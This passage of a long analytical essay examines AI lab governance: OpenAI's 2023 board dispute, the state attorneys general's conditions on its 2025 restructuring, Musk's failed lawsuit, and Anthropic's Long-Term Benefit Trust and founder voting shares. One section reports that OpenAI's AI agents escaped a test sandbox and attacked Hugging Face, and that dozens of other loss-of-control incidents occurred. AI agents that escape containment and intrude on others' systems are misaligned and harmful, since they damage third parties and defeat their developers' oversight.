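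The staff letter is weak evidence of what employees thought of Altman. Some surely admired him, others wanted to sell their shares, and Toner has said that many feared retaliation if they did not support him. These motives hardly mattered to the directors, who had to decide whether the company could survive if most of those employees left.

After Sutskever changed sides, the three independent directors still had a majority of the four-member board. They could legally have kept Shear and refused to resign. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they had all the formal authority but almost no real authority. This gap is the best evidence that the structure itself was at fault.

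Nobody tested the staff's threat to leave, however, and Microsoft had reasons to want them to stay at OpenAI. Nadella testified that hiring Altman's team was not his preference and that he mainly feared losing them to competitors. He also said Microsoft had taken "a massive dependency" on OpenAI, as GeekWire reported from the trial. The directors could perhaps have used Microsoft's reluctance to bargain for better terms, but only by risking the company.

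The directors disagreed over that risk. Sutskever recalled that when executives told them OpenAI would not survive without Altman and that its collapse would betray the mission, Toner replied that a collapse could be consistent with the mission. She had a point in principle, because the nonprofit existed to benefit humanity and the company was only a means to that end. But a collapse that weekend would probably have moved the same research to Microsoft, with no nonprofit above it. Sutskever's own answer was that a collapse was "definitely" not consistent with the mission. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*, he had first raised his concerns about Altman because he feared OpenAI could be "destroyed". He gave much the same reason for later supporting Altman's return.

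Some people think the board was wrong about Altman. In an email published in *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026), Scott of Microsoft attributed the firing to Sutskever being "increasingly at odds with his boss". Parts of the memo do read like ordinary complaints about a manager. One complaint was that Altman had neither accepted nor rejected conditions that Dario Amodei had set while Amodei still worked at OpenAI. Another accused Altman of lying because, as Sutskever later summarised it, he had told Sutskever and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run.

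The testimony since then has mostly helped the directors' case. Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley all described a chief executive whose word they could not trust. Their accounts are not fully independent, because Sutskever relied on Murati and the independent directors relied partly on Sutskever. Sutskever now runs his own AI company, Safe Superintelligence, which gives him a motive to criticise OpenAI, but he still has a financial interest in OpenAI. Musk's lawyers used these witnesses to attack Altman's credibility (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026), so the jury heard them as part of one side's argument. Even allowing for this, the charge that Altman misled colleagues looks stronger than it did in November 2023.

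It is harder to say whether that justified dismissing him at once. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit's board should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive. Musk's side paid him, and he assumed that the facts its lawyer put to him were true. His principle is still a good one for a board like OpenAI's, which had few other ways to learn what the company was doing. It supports acting against Altman, but not necessarily within a day and without hearing his side.

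A more hopeful interpretation is that the check worked. Altman had to accept an investigation and spent more than three months off the board. The company got stricter rules and more experienced directors. Smith warned Altman that Summers would decide his future and was "so mercurial", which suggests that Microsoft did not see Summers as a safe choice. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Summers or Taylor.

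However, Altman, who was under investigation, helped to choose the people who would judge him, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, commented on the candidates. Nadella had suggested Desmond-Hellmann, whom the board elected the following March. Asked why none of his suggestions came from a safety background, he said that he had not thought safety was the problem. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned the new directors had less experience in it than their predecessors. This was at least a step towards capture of the board. Three of the four directors who had removed Altman lost their seats, while he got his job back and soon rejoined the board, so later directors had good reason to hesitate before trying the same thing.

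### What a better prepared board could have done

Before removing Altman, the independent directors could have had their own lawyers interview the people named in Sutskever's memo and ask Altman for his side. WilmerHale's later inquiry for the new board took three months, but a narrower one might have taken a few weeks. Sutskever feared that Altman would stop any process he heard about, which was a serious objection. The board could have reduced that risk by putting Altman on leave while the lawyers worked, and employees would probably have accepted this more easily than a dismissal. By the time the new board commissioned its inquiry, the old directors had no say in who would run it.

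The directors could also have asked Murati beforehand whether she would stay in the post and defend the decision in public. If she had said no, they could have looked for someone else before the announcement. They could have asked Pachocki and the other research leaders for the same commitment. Telling Nadella a day earlier, with documented reasons, would have been riskier because he might have warned Altman, but it would have given him an explanation for the decision other than jealousy. The directors could also have waited until the share sale closed, or promised on the first day that it would go ahead.

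The board had less drastic options long before that. For almost a year after ChatGPT's release, it could have required written notice of every major launch. This would have given Altman a clear rule to follow and the directors a clear breach to cite if he ignored it. They could also have tried to fill the three empty seats with people who had run large organisations and knew how to handle a dispute with a chief executive.

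None of this would have changed Microsoft's ownership of the computers OpenAI used. In 2019, OpenAI gave Microsoft exclusive rights to supply its cloud computing in return for Microsoft's first $1 billion investment. To be able to dismiss a popular chief executive against Microsoft's wishes, the board would have needed another supplier, and the best time to insist on one was before OpenAI signed that agreement.

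## Attorneys general and courts as enforcers of OpenAI's mission

After November 2023, OpenAI's directors had little reason to risk another fight with Altman, but outsiders could still try to hold the company to its mission. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, spent much of 2025 bargaining with OpenAI over a plan to restructure it. Musk, who had given the nonprofit about $38 million in its early years, sued OpenAI in federal court.

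### Who may enforce a charity's purpose

A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors, and the people it exists to help are often too many and too loosely defined to go to court. American states therefore give the task to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. In Delaware, where OpenAI registered its nonprofit, the attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general has a similar role under a statute cited in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI. The statute also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, so both attorneys general supervise OpenAI.

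Directors can also sue on a nonprofit's behalf, and many states let a single director sue colleagues who misuse its assets. This helps only if a director disagrees with the others and is willing to sue them.

Donors are in a weaker position because a gift normally ends their say over the money. They can sue only in limited cases, such as when the gift came with written conditions or created a trust for a specific purpose. This rule protects charities from donors who later regret their gifts, but it often leaves nobody able to act if the attorney general is too busy or unwilling.

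### From the plan of December 2024 to October 2025

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. Under the plan OpenAI published that December, a public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and pursue charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more power over the business than any other minority shareholder, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign run by lawyers and advocates, including a former OpenAI employee.

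Opponents of the plan wanted different things. In April 2025, more than fifty organisations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop the conversion until he had worked out what the nonprofit's assets were worth, and then to make OpenAI transfer that value to independent nonprofits (San Francisco Foundation, *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*). The transfer would have made those nonprofits very rich but given them no power over OpenAI's models. Not For Private Gain put more emphasis on keeping the original nonprofit in control, since charities with only money couldn't stop a dangerous release.

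On 5 May 2025 OpenAI gave up the central part of its restructuring plan and said its nonprofit would keep control of the business, which would still become a public benefit corporation (PBC). Ten days later, in a letter to California Attorney General Rob Bonta titled *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI complained that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

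The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. They probably deserve much of the credit, since both could have sued to block the conversion. But keeping the nonprofit in control also had advantages for OpenAI's leaders. Not For Private Gain cites a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover bid from Musk. The campaign argues that if most of the nonprofit's directors were loyal to the business, such rights would mainly strengthen those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft.

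OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a warrant entitling it to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, according to Fortune (2025), but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft.

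Not For Private Gain compared the old structure with the plan and the outcome:

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full control of management | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints and can remove directors; approves safety and security decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | Always | No | In safety and security decisions only |
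| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above investors' cap | Reportedly 9–19%; no cap | 26% and a warrant; no cap |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Attorneys general can oversee | The whole business, through the nonprofit | The nonprofit's charitable work | The nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed conditions |

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI made separate but largely matching commitments to the two states. Jennings recorded them in a statement of no objection, and Bonta recorded them in a memorandum that both sides signed.

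The Foundation's control rests on its Class N stock in OpenAI Group. While it holds that stock, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The California Attorney General's memorandum also lists changes that need the Foundation's written approval, including a new mission, a sale of material assets, and most new shares that would carry votes for directors.

Shareholders can also remove directors. Not For Private Gain found that the company's charter requires a two-thirds vote to do so and bars shareholders from removing more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to be in favour for it to pass. If the Foundation held only 15%, less than 80% of the other shares would be enough, so this protection weakens as OpenAI issues new shares. Even if shareholders removed a director,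 the Foundation would choose the replacement.

The Foundation could also give up its Class N stock, and the memorandum leaves that decision to the Foundation's board. Bonta would probably hear about it beforehand, because OpenAI must notify him of any change of control, but the memorandum gives him no veto.

On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, whereas a PBC's directors must usually balance its mission against shareholders' interests. This rule is much stronger than the usual duty, but it applies to only some decisions. It doesn't cover lobbying, for example, unless OpenAI chooses to treat lobbying as a safety matter. Not For Private Gain (2026) complained that OpenAI had never publicly explained which decisions the rule covers, and asked whether the Foundation's safety committee, which can halt a release, had reviewed the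 company's contract with the Pentagon.

Most of the people who must apply this rule sit on both boards. When OpenAI restructured, every director of the Foundation except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was also a director of OpenAI Group. Altman, the chief executive, was on both boards, so he helped govern the charity that appoints the people who could dismiss him. OpenAI had one year to ensure that a second director served only on the Foundation's board. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties, given partly by OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer. A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, but the board itself decides who qualifies.

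Bonta also secured regular access to information. Members of the Foundation's board must be available to meet with his office twice a year, and senior executives four times a year. OpenAI Group must publish a report on its mission every year, which Delaware law alone would not require. The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, a material cut in the rights of the Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days begin only once he has all the material facts, and the Foundation pays for any experts he needs.

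The memorandum sets no fines or other automatic penalties, so if OpenAI broke it, Bonta would have to take the dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. He kept all his other legal powers, and neither side can end the agreement alone. His promise not to object to the restructuring depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information. If OpenAI had hidden something important, he could argue that the promise no longer bound him. A judge would probably still hesitate to undo the restructuring after new investors had bought shares in reliance on it.

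### Gains, gaps and compliance

Some critics thought the attorneys general had achieved little. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had earlier argued that OpenAI had clearly operated as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. Altman's dismissal that month is an obvious counterexample to Weissman's claim, though its reversal within five days tends to support him.

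Not For Private Gain was more positive in November 2025, calling the restructuring a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Its strongest criticism was that if directors who sit on both the Foundation's and the company's boards put the company first, the Foundation's right to replace them would mean almost nothing.

Not For Private Gain also regretted the end of OpenAI's promises to reserve AGI for the nonprofit to govern and to cap investors' profits so that any enormous gains would go to humanity. OpenAI kept a third promise, to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first and help it instead. That promise is in the OpenAI Charter, a public statement of principles that OpenAI Group has agreed to follow. The campaign thought the promise would legally bind the company only if its certificate of incorporation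 also contained it.

The warrant creates a less obvious problem because its deadline gives the Foundation a financial reason to prefer speed. OpenAI accurately presented the shares and warrant as a way to make the nonprofit the largest long-term beneficiary of its success, but the more money the deal could add to the Foundation's grant budget, the more a delay could cost it.

In September 2026 the Not For Private Gain campaign checked 20 of OpenAI's commitments against public evidence. It found that OpenAI had clearly kept five, such as staying in California and leaving the Class N stock with the Foundation. It presumed compliance with eight more because nothing public suggested otherwise. It listed three as potential breaches, one as partly met, one as uncertain and two as not yet due. The campaign is an advocacy group, but it gives specific reasons for its judgments. Outsiders could confirm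 compliance with only five of the 20 commitments, partly because several of the contracts behind them are secret.

One potential breach is of OpenAI's duty to give the Foundation the staff and services it reasonably needs. The campaign found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to oversee the company. The Foundation had hired people to make grants but had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at Musk's trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That is an odd way for a chair to describe a body with the final say over safety, though it may be a fair description of who does the technical work.

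At that point OpenAI had not published an annual report or named the second director who would sit only on the Foundation's board. Both were due in late October 2026. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July, sat on both boards, and each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer.

### The states' response to the Hugging Face attack

The most serious test of these arrangements came in July 2026. About 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents had escaped from a test environment meant to keep them off the internet. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

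Fifteen other attorneys general acted first, telling OpenAI in August to preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing and stop the tests until it could run them safely (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, 2026). Neither Bonta nor Jennings joined them. Bonta announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. Baker (2026) reported on 2 November, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that Jennings's department had also served one.

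On 16 November Bonta sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group. He accuses them of misleading the public about safety and of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to the complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told his investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has ruled on these allegations.

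OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found, and cited the company's stronger safeguards and published technical reports (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He has a point, since models from Anthropic and Meta had also got into other organisations' systems. But Not For Private Gain considered OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity to the test on 27 June and advised that they did not need to stop it.

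Bonta could have brought both claims in this case against a company with no nonprofit parent. One uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other treats the unsafe testing as a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community or a large number of people. Press accounts of the suit do not mention the 2025 memorandum. Consumer law may have been easier to use. To show that the Foundation's directors had failed in their duties, he would have to prove what they knew and why they acted as they did.

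Bonta wants the court to order secure test environments and monitoring systems, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents once against both defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of this size, although a court might count many more violations. Bonta is also seeking the surrender of profits, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). That and the court orders would matter far more than the penalties. Any payment by the Foundation would come out of charitable funds.

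### The planned share offering

OpenAI filed confidentially for a share offering in June 2026, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). The 42 states were investigating user safety, child protection and the company's use of data. Because the filing was confidential, the public could not tell from it whether OpenAI meant to change the Foundation's rights. In September, Not For Private Gain found no amendment to the charter since the restructuring and asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contract would survive a listing.

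Under the memorandum, OpenAI cannot strip the Class N stock of its powers without the Foundation's consent, and the Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' notice before consenting. An ordinary sale of new shares could still reduce the Foundation's percentage stake without changing those powers.

Campaigners have asked Bonta to step in before then, though they can't make him use any evidence they give him. A coalition that includes the Economic Security Project wants him to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and to check whether the Foundation's governance protects it from conflicts of interest. Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* describes another request, about a contract between OpenAI and the chip company Cerebras.

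### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded a rival, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024. He said Altman and Brockman had broken an understanding that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit for the public's benefit, and had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity". He also sued Microsoft, and wanted the court to unwind OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit structure. Reports of the money at stake differ, and Mediafax's *Elon Musk anunță că face apel după ce pierde procesul* put it at $150 billion.

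OpenAI answered that it had never made a binding agreement to stay purely nonprofit, and that it needed commercial investment because advanced AI is so expensive to develop. Its lead lawyer, Bill Savitt, called the case an attempt to sabotage a competitor.

In April 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office declined to join Musk's suit against OpenAI because it did not see how the action served the public interest, according to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025). Bonta was negotiating with OpenAI himself at the time and may not have wanted a competitor's lawsuit to determine the terms.

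The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the case.

A statute of limitations gives plaintiffs a fixed time to sue, often starting when they knew or should have known of the harm. The cut-off dates for Musk's three counts were August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The jury found that any harm to Musk occurred before those dates. By August 2021, OpenAI had had a for-profit subsidiary for about two years, and the court concluded that Musk knew or should have known where the company was heading.

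Because Musk's claims were filed too late, the court did not have to decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) is right that the result neither proves nor disproves his accusation. Musk complained that he had lost on a "technicality", but time limits matter because memories fade and because people act on existing arrangements. In this case, investors had put billions of dollars into the structure he wanted to undo.

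The time limit on suing is especially awkward when a charity changes in small steps. OpenAI added a capped-profit subsidiary in 2019, took investment from Microsoft over several years and removed the cap in 2025. A donor who sues at the first step can show little harm, but one who waits until the harm is plain may be told that he should have foreseen it and sued earlier.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Press reports in summer 2026 of an appeal to that court were about a different case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

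### What each kind of enforcer can do

Unlike Musk, the attorneys general changed OpenAI's structure. They had an undisputed right to act and could object before the restructuring closed, when OpenAI most wanted their answer. A donor like Musk must first show that his gift gave him a right to sue, and then that he sued in time. His case reached a jury almost seven months after the restructuring closed.

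Neither route is fast enough to prevent an accident. Jennings's review took over a year, and Bonta sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face. Twenty-one days' notice of a change in share rights would not help anyone stop an unsafe test a few days away. Stopping the test would depend on people inside OpenAI, or on the Foundation's safety committee if someone tells it in time.

Attorneys general can learn a great deal but often keep it private. The public knows nothing about what happened at the regular meetings, and the figure of 80 incidents became public only because Bonta sued. Although Musk lost, his trial put much more on the public record, including sworn accounts of Altman's dismissal and Taylor's description of the Foundation. Campaigners have since used the new evidence to press Bonta.

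Musk's motives were mixed, since he owned a competitor and stood to gain if OpenAI lost. Attorneys general also have other interests, because they are elected and their states benefit from large companies. The preamble to the California Attorney General's memorandum praises OpenAI for thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefit to California. The memorandum's first condition concerns the location of OpenAI's headquarters, which does nothing for the safety of AGI. An attorney general who worries that a company might leave has a reason to settle. This doesn't mean that Bonta gave up the mission to protect jobs, and his later suit suggests he didn't.

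Musk asked for far more drastic remedies than either state did, which may have made a judge less likely to grant them. The states' conditions left the company intact, with Altman in charge and the Foundation still able to replace the company's directors. Jennings and Bonta, like DeepMind's founders before they sold to Google, had the most leverage while the other side still needed their agreement. They could regain some of it if OpenAI needs to change the Class N stock's rights before it sells shares to the public.

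## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its founders' voting share

Anthropic has no charitable parent like the one that allowed Delaware and California to bargain with OpenAI. Its seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started Anthropic the next year. In 2023 the company gave a trust the right to choose some of its directors. When Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, the founders received a majority of the general shareholder vote. It is hard to tell whether the founders or the trustees would win a dispute, partly because Anthropic kept important documents private for years.

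### The Trust as Anthropic designed it in 2023

Anthropic's public purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, the Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to help ensure that managers responsibly balance this purpose against the company's other goals. The trustees are supposed to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

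The Trust's power comes from its Class T stock. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trustees would elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. Each step depended on time or on how much money the company had raised. The certificate of incorporation set the last step for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first.

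The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's certificate, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the shares. The trustees have no veto of their own, so they would have to use the notice period to persuade or replace directors.

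Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. On paper, this stops the founders from appointing friends, but it also leaves outsiders no obvious way to replace trustees who have grown too close to the company.

The trust agreement gives the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough, the right to enforce the Trust's purpose. Members of the public cannot use this right, even if they think the trustees are neglecting humanity's interests. The stockholders who qualify would probably worry more about trustees neglecting profit.

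### The argument that the Trust was powerless

When Anthropic announced the Trust, it disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe for an experimental design and said the required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained power, but it did not publish the thresholds.

Stein-Perlman, in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. How serious this is depends on the missing figures. If nearly all stockholders had to agree, one large stockholder could protect the Trust by refusing. With a lower threshold, the founders and a few big investors, who are the people most likely to object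 to a costly safety decision, might together be able to end it.

The certificate that Anthropic amended in September 2026 partly addresses the criticism. loops found nothing in it that would let other shareholders override the Trust. The certificate did allow Class T stock to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the Trust and of supermajorities of several other classes.

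Delaware law gave the Trust some further protection. A company's board must normally propose any change to its certificate of incorporation before shareholders vote on it, and a class of shares gets a separate vote on changes that would harm its rights. Shareholders who wanted to amend the certificate to remove the Trust's powers would have needed a board on which the Trust could choose most of the directors to propose the amendment.

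The trust agreement was still private in early October 2026. Since the certificate contained no override, loops concluded that it must be in the agreement, presumably as a right for some large majority of shareholders to dissolve the Trust. A paper covered by Fortune (2026) also assumed that a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust, but still preferred Anthropic's model to OpenAI's.

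There was also a private voting agreement, and the Trust seems to have been a party to it. The agreement may have been harmless, but such agreements can commit a shareholder to vote for particular directors. The Trust would be much less independent if it had promised its votes to somebody else.

Stein-Perlman was therefore right about the secrecy, but calling the Trust "powerless" now looks too strong, because it has appointed several board members. However, none is known to have joined over the founders' objections, and only such an appointment would show how much power the trustees have.

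### The Trust's directors and the vacant seat

Anthropic's board has grown from five seats to seven, and the Trust fills four of them. Popular AI reports that on 14 April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. According to loops, the Trust's other directors were then Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Jay Kreps, a software executive. Anthropic did not announce who had chosen Liddell, and loops worked it out by elimination. Narasimhan's appointment therefore gave directors chosen by the Trust a majority on the board for the first time.

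The Trust may have been entitled to elect a majority of the board much earlier. Anthropic had raised more than $6 billion by late 2024, but the eight-month countdown began only when the board formally determined that it had.

The Trust's majority lasted about five weeks. Kreps resigned in May, leaving three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The Trust still had the right to restore its majority by naming one more director, but until it did, Dario Amodei had the deciding vote on most matters.

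loops found the seat still empty on 7 October and urged the Trust to fill it. The directors' shareholdings that Financial Express later took from the prospectus include no replacement for Kreps. It can take months to find a suitable director, particularly for a company about to sell shares, so the vacancy need not mean that anyone was obstructing the Trust.

The timing was still unfortunate. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September that Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve the founders' new voting power. The board settled this change, the most important to the company's governance since 2023, while the Trust's directors held only half its seats. Those directors may well have supported the change, and Amodei's personal interest in it might have prevented him from breaking a tie, but a fourth director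 would have given the Trust a stronger position in any negotiation.

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the directors they choose do. At the offering price of $83 a share, Narasimhan's holding was worth about $14.6 million, and Hastings's and Liddell's were worth about $780,000 each. Liddell and his wife also expressed interest in buying up to $3 million of shares in the offering, and a charitable fund that Hastings set up was considering buying up to $300 million. These sums are small for people this rich, and companies commonly pay directors in shares. Still, the directors would lose money if a safety decision lowered the share price.

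### The five classes of shares

Anthropic filed confidentially for a public offering on 1 June 2026 and published its registration statement on 26 October. The company listed with five classes of stock:

| Class | Holder | Vote | Share in profits and assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One vote per share; together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
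| F | Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund holds another 846.8 million Class N shares, roughly 5% of the company, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon could therefore sell its holding to buyers who would be able to vote, but this would not reduce the founders' 50.1% voting share.

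The Class F share carries a vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of every director the Trust does not choose. Before the listing, holders of preferred stock had elected Razavi. The founders' Class F vote now determines who fills her seat, as well as those of Dario and Daniela Amodei, so outside investors no longer control any board seat.

The founders' votes can also decide whether shareholders approve a merger or a change to the certificate of incorporation. The board normally has to approve such steps first, so the founders can more easily block a sale of the company than force one. These steps would usually need the agreement of both the founders and the Trust, which acts through the directors it elects.

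Anthropic makes limited use of its exemptions as a controlled company. Financial Express reports that most of its directors and all members of its audit and pay committees are independent, so only the nominations and governance committee departs from the usual rules. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members were Narasimhan and Liddell when Anthropic filed.

### How the founders' share votes

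The size of the Class F vote depends on the number of Class A shares. If *A* is the number of Class A votes and *F* is the number of votes that the founders' share carries, then

*F* / (*A* + *F*) = 0.501, so *F* = (0.501 / 0.499) × *A* ≈ 1.004*A*.

The founders' Class F share carries about 100.4 votes for every 100 Class A votes, so the founders would win even if every other shareholder voted against them. If Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares, the founders' share would gain about 1.004 billion votes. In practice, their margin would be larger because many small shareholders never vote. If holders of only 80 of every 100 Class A shares voted, and all voted no, the founders would win by about 100.4 to 80.

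Each founder also personally controls the votes from their own Class A shares. After selling about 3.4 million shares apiece in the offering, for roughly $280 million at the offering price, each kept between 237 million and 241 million, worth just under $20 billion. These figures include some options and stock units that had not yet become shares. Each founder's holding carries about 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express, so the seven have about 11.2%. Including their other votes, they would cast around 61% of the total if they all agreed.

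The seven members of the Founder LLC get one vote each on how to use the Class F share, so any four can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The other three could vote their personal shares against the decision, but those shares would total less than 5% of the total vote. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member and has no say in the Class F vote.

If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share splits its votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Such a deadlock can't happen while all seven vote yes or no, but it could if one abstained or left. If the remaining six split three to three and 70% of the Class A votes favoured a proposal, 70% of the Class F votes would go in favour too, and the proposal would pass. Public investors and the founders, through their own Class A shares, would therefore decide the matter.

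As founders leave the LLC, fewer people are needed to control the founders' voting share. If five founders remain, three can direct it, and if three remain, two can. The share disappears only after the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so two people could in principle control a majority of Anthropic's general vote.

The founders would keep this control even if they gave away their wealth. Each has pledged to donate 80% of their Anthropic equity. If they all did so and gave up the votes on the donated shares, their personal holdings would fall to roughly 2% of the total vote at the current number of shares, while the Class F share would still carry 50.1%. A donation does not always transfer the vote, since Dario Amodei has kept the right to vote 4.6 million shares held by charitable funds. Lichtenberg notes that founders could give away as much as 98% of their shares and keep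 their say over the Class F vote. The advantage is that a founder does not have to stay rich to stay influential. The drawback is that founders who donate most of their shares have less of their own money at risk if they run the company badly, which is a risk that disciplines most controlling owners.

Once the Class F share is gone, ordinary shareholders will elect the directors whom the Trust does not choose. According to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms. This slows attempts to take over the board. The Class T share has no expiry date, so if nothing else changes, the Trust will be the only body able to choose most of the board after the founders leave.

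### Whether founders and employees can overrule the Trust

thezvi concluded from the October filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that with the employees they can overrule the Trust. The Class F share alone would not give them that power, because it has no vote on the Trust's directors. His reading depends on what the employees' Class E shares can do.

The Class E shares carry no economic rights, and Anthropic describes their vote as covering only "certain limited matters", which Popular AI calls "specified protections". If these include the Trust's right to elect directors, Anthropic may require the employees' consent in addition to the trustees', in which case the shares protect the Trust. Or it may let the founders and employees act without the trustees, in which case thezvi would be right.

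The September certificate seems to fit the protective version better, since it required the Trust's consent before anyone could convert the Class T stock. However, that certificate predates the Class F and Class E shares, and thezvi was working from the newer document. The filing also contains provisions for what happens if the Class T stock goes away, which Anthropic says are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". These provisions and the 2023 supermajority rule make it likely that some form of override exists. It is plausible, but not established, that founders and employees now hold it.

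If they do hold it, investors with a financial reason to weaken the Trust could no longer end it by themselves, which would be an important change from 2023. Employees could also refuse to help the founders remove trustees who had a good reason for intervening. They know more about the models than shareholders do, and many presumably joined because they care about safety.

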